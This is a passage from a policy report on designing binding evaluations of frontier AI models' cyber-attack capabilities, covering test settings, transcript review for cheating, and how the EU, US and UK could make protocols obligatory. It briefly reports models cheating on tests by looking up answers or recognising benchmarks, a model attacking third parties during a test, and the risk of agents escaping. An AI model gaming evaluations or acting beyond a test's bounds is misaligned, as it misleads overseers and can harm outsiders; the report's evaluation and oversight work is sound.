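| Threat model | A criminal group with ordinary hacking skills, no inside access and several weeks to try | Open: the Network has not settled whether every evaluation needs one |
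| Tasks | 400 private tasks on different software and networks; three complete network attacks, scored separately | Agreed on explaining the choice and reporting separately; not on the number |
| Model version | Exact version, settings and hosting; safeguards off, then on | Agreed on recording these; the choice of safeguards depends on the purpose |
| Tools | Common attack software, package downloads and a short list of approved websites | Agreed that access matters; not on one rule |
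| Computing budget | Up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with scores also given at 2.5 and 10 million | Agreed on reporting effort; not on the amount |
| Human baseline | Five security professionals attempt 40 randomly chosen tasks | Useful for some purposes; not always required |
| Cheating checks | Two AI reviewers read every transcript; people read all flagged ones and 100 others | Agreed on reviewing transcripts; methods vary |
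| Uncertainty | Five attempts per task; a 95% interval for the wider class | Agreed on intervals and repeated trials; not on the number of attempts |
| Test environment | Isolated network, live monitoring that can stop a run, staff on call | Agreed on isolation; rules for agents are still developing |
| Report | Public summary, with fuller versions for the regulator and developer | Agreed on the main contents; not on a fixed template |

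If the model in the earlier example took this test, its score would have a margin of about 4 points. A score of 60% would then be clearly above the threshold, and a score of about 50% would let a provider show that a model was below it.

The threat model comes first because the other choices depend on it. A test that triggers a legal duty needs a theory of harm, because without one nobody can explain why the threshold is 55% and not 40%. A simple comparison of models on public benchmarks doesn't need one, as some people in the Network's discussions pointed out.

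Choosing which tools to give a model involves a compromise between realism and control. Full internet access matches what a real attacker has, but it also lets a model look up the answers or, as AISI found in July, attack third parties. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In cyber tests it lets models install software packages and visit approved websites. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its testing, after security changes made with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

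Clear rules for the model matter as much as the network settings. On one benchmark, CAISI originally told models not to look up any additional information about a software flaw. It changed the instructions because human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it, and CAISI thought models should be able to do the same. The new instructions allow this but still ban looking up published analyses and ready-made attack code.

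CAISI also counts a run as a failure if the model reaches the goal without using the flaw that the task specifies. This is sensible for measuring one skill, but a criminal who got in another way would still have access, so the specimen report should count such runs separately. A model that only found the answer online would get no credit in either count.

CAISI found that combining several AI reviewers to check transcripts gave steadier results than relying on one, and that reviewers worked much better when they knew the intended solution. People still need to check transcripts that the AI reviewers passed. If they read 100 at random and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the passed transcripts contain cheating they would have recognised. NIST still lists as an open question how far evaluators should trust AI systems to judge other AI systems.

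The computing budget is the hardest item to set in advance. With five attempts at each of 400 tasks, the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt allows up to 100 billion tokens in total, though many attempts would end early. The Network has not decided whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing counts as good practice. Reporting scores at three budgets lets readers see whether the model was still improving when it reached the limit. If it was, the evaluator should describe the score as a minimum.

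The report's contents come mainly from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from ISED, Canada's industry department, that the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for the Network. The paper recommends stating the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. The evaluator should withhold jailbreaks and dangerous questions from the public, but can give them to the developer or a trusted government body. It should also keep a large share of the test questions private.

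### How the EU could make a protocol binding

NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the safety chapter of the Code of Practice already requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports its own conclusions), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat the test). These requirements apply only to providers that sign the Code, and a provider could satisfy them with many different tests.

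Since the Digital Omnibus, the Commission can no longer give the Code general validity across the EU. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission write common rules by implementing act, a type of secondary legislation, if a code isn't ready or the AI Office finds it inadequate. The Commission accepted the Code as adequate in August 2025, so it has no obvious reason to write such rules now.

This leaves harmonised standards as the main route. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. Following it is voluntary, but it is very hard to ignore in practice because other providers have to show that their own methods are adequate.

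No harmonised standard for GPAI models exists yet. The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC covered high-risk AI systems, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. If standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, and following them creates the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. That power might be more useful for frontier models than for most products, because the Commission could update its specifications without waiting for a committee to write a new standard.

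In the meantime, the AI Office can use the Network's guidance without making it law. Article 55 requires methods that reflect the state of the art, and the EU belongs to the Network that published the July document. A provider that reported a benchmark score with no margin of error would find it hard to argue that its method was state of the art. A court might still disagree, so it would be fairer to providers if the AI Office stated its position clearly than if they learned it in an investigation.

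### How American guidance becomes an obligation

In the United States, government contracts are the quickest way to require a standard evaluation. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) evaluate models for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI. If the GSA wrote AI 800-2 into its contracts, companies would have to follow it to sell through the platform.

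Contracts have already made some NIST cybersecurity guidance binding. In 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, on how companies should protect sensitive federal information. The Defense Department then required its suppliers, through their contracts, to adopt the guidance by the end of 2017. Most suppliers assessed themselves, and many did not fully comply. In November 2025 the department began to phase in outside assessments. The lesson for AI is that contracts can make guidance binding quickly, but someone still has to check that suppliers comply.

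State law can have a similar effect. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, and must then comply with that framework. If the developer writes that it follows AI 800-2, a voluntary guide, it becomes legally bound to do so. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and auditors will need a recognised method to check a developer's tests against. The voluntary White House Accord could also refer to NIST's guidance.

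NIST is also trying to speed up formal standards by writing "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can develop further. NIST says one of the first two will cover testing and evaluation, though it will offer a general framework and no specific test methods. In its zero draft on documentation, NIST explains that the word "shall" marks what an organisation must do before it can truthfully claim to conform, and creates no legal duty. This makes the text easy to use in a contract, because a buyer can demand conformity.

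### Britain's missing route

The UK has the testers and the software but no comparable way of making a protocol binding on developers. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", though the good practice it develops with industry could later inform formal standards. The programme goes beyond evaluation because AISI thinks some risks now appear while a company is still developing a model.

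Ministers could start with public purchasing, as the Americans have. They could require any company that sells a frontier model to the health service or a ministry to supply results from a specified test. To cover developers that don't sell to the British government, ministers would need a law such as the narrow bill that the Tony Blair Institute favours. AISI's good practice would give that law some technical content, but until such a law exists, developers can choose whether to follow that practice.

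### One shared test or several

NIST is trying both approaches. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses private data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Every model gets the same test, and developers can't train their models on it beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the evaluation will begin with models that handle both images and text.

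In August NIST published a draft with the opposite emphasis. NIST AI 200-2 gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. ANSI, which coordinates private standards in the United States, contrasts this with relying on "one-size-fits-all tests" in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's reason, given in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is that requirements differ greatly from one field to another.

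The approaches suit different users. A bank choosing a customer-service agent should test it on its own customers' questions. A regulator with a legal threshold needs to compare models from different providers and guard against providers choosing whichever test favors them. If a model's true success rate is 60% and its provider can choose from five equally good sets of 100 tasks, the lowest of the five scores will be about 54% on average. By reporting only that score, the provider could get under a 55% threshold without cheating on any test.

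But a flaw in a single shared test affects every result. On one popular software benchmark, for example, agents could find solutions in the project's history. The community could work out how much this had affected the rankings only because evaluators had published their transcripts. A shared test also gives every developer the same target, and models may learn to recognise the test.

A reasonable compromise is one shared procedure with several private sets of tasks. The standard would specify the statistics, the cheating checks and the report, and different institutes would write the tasks. Every set would include a few of the same tasks, to show whether one set was harder than another. Either the regulator would choose which set to use, or the provider would have to report its results on all of them. New tasks could replace old ones every few months without a change to the standard.

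### Accepting each other's results

Governments that share a procedure don't have to accept each other's results. Unless they agree to accept some of them, a developer might have to give the same unprotected model to CAISI, AISI and the AI Office for three versions of the same cyber test. Repeating the test takes time and creates more chances for an attacker to steal the model or for an agent to escape.

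The AI Office could accept a CAISI cyber score as evidence and still apply its own view of how much risk is acceptable. Drug regulators already work this way. Since 2019, the EU and the United States have relied on each other's factory inspections for most human medicines, after spending years checking each other's inspectors. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

For this to work, the receiving government would need the exact model version, the settings, the budget and the logs as well as the score, and the right to ask questions. Recognition would be fragile if one government could stop another from seeing this evidence. Some of CAISI's tests may be classified, and the White House showed in September that it was prepared to hold up British access to American models.

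Governments should also repeat some of the tests they could accept from each other, or they would all rely on mistakes like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy. The Network's members could begin by accepting each other's automated benchmarks, where their methods are closest, and rerunning perhaps one in ten. They have much less basis for accepting each other's tests of agents, because they haven't yet agreed on how to run them.
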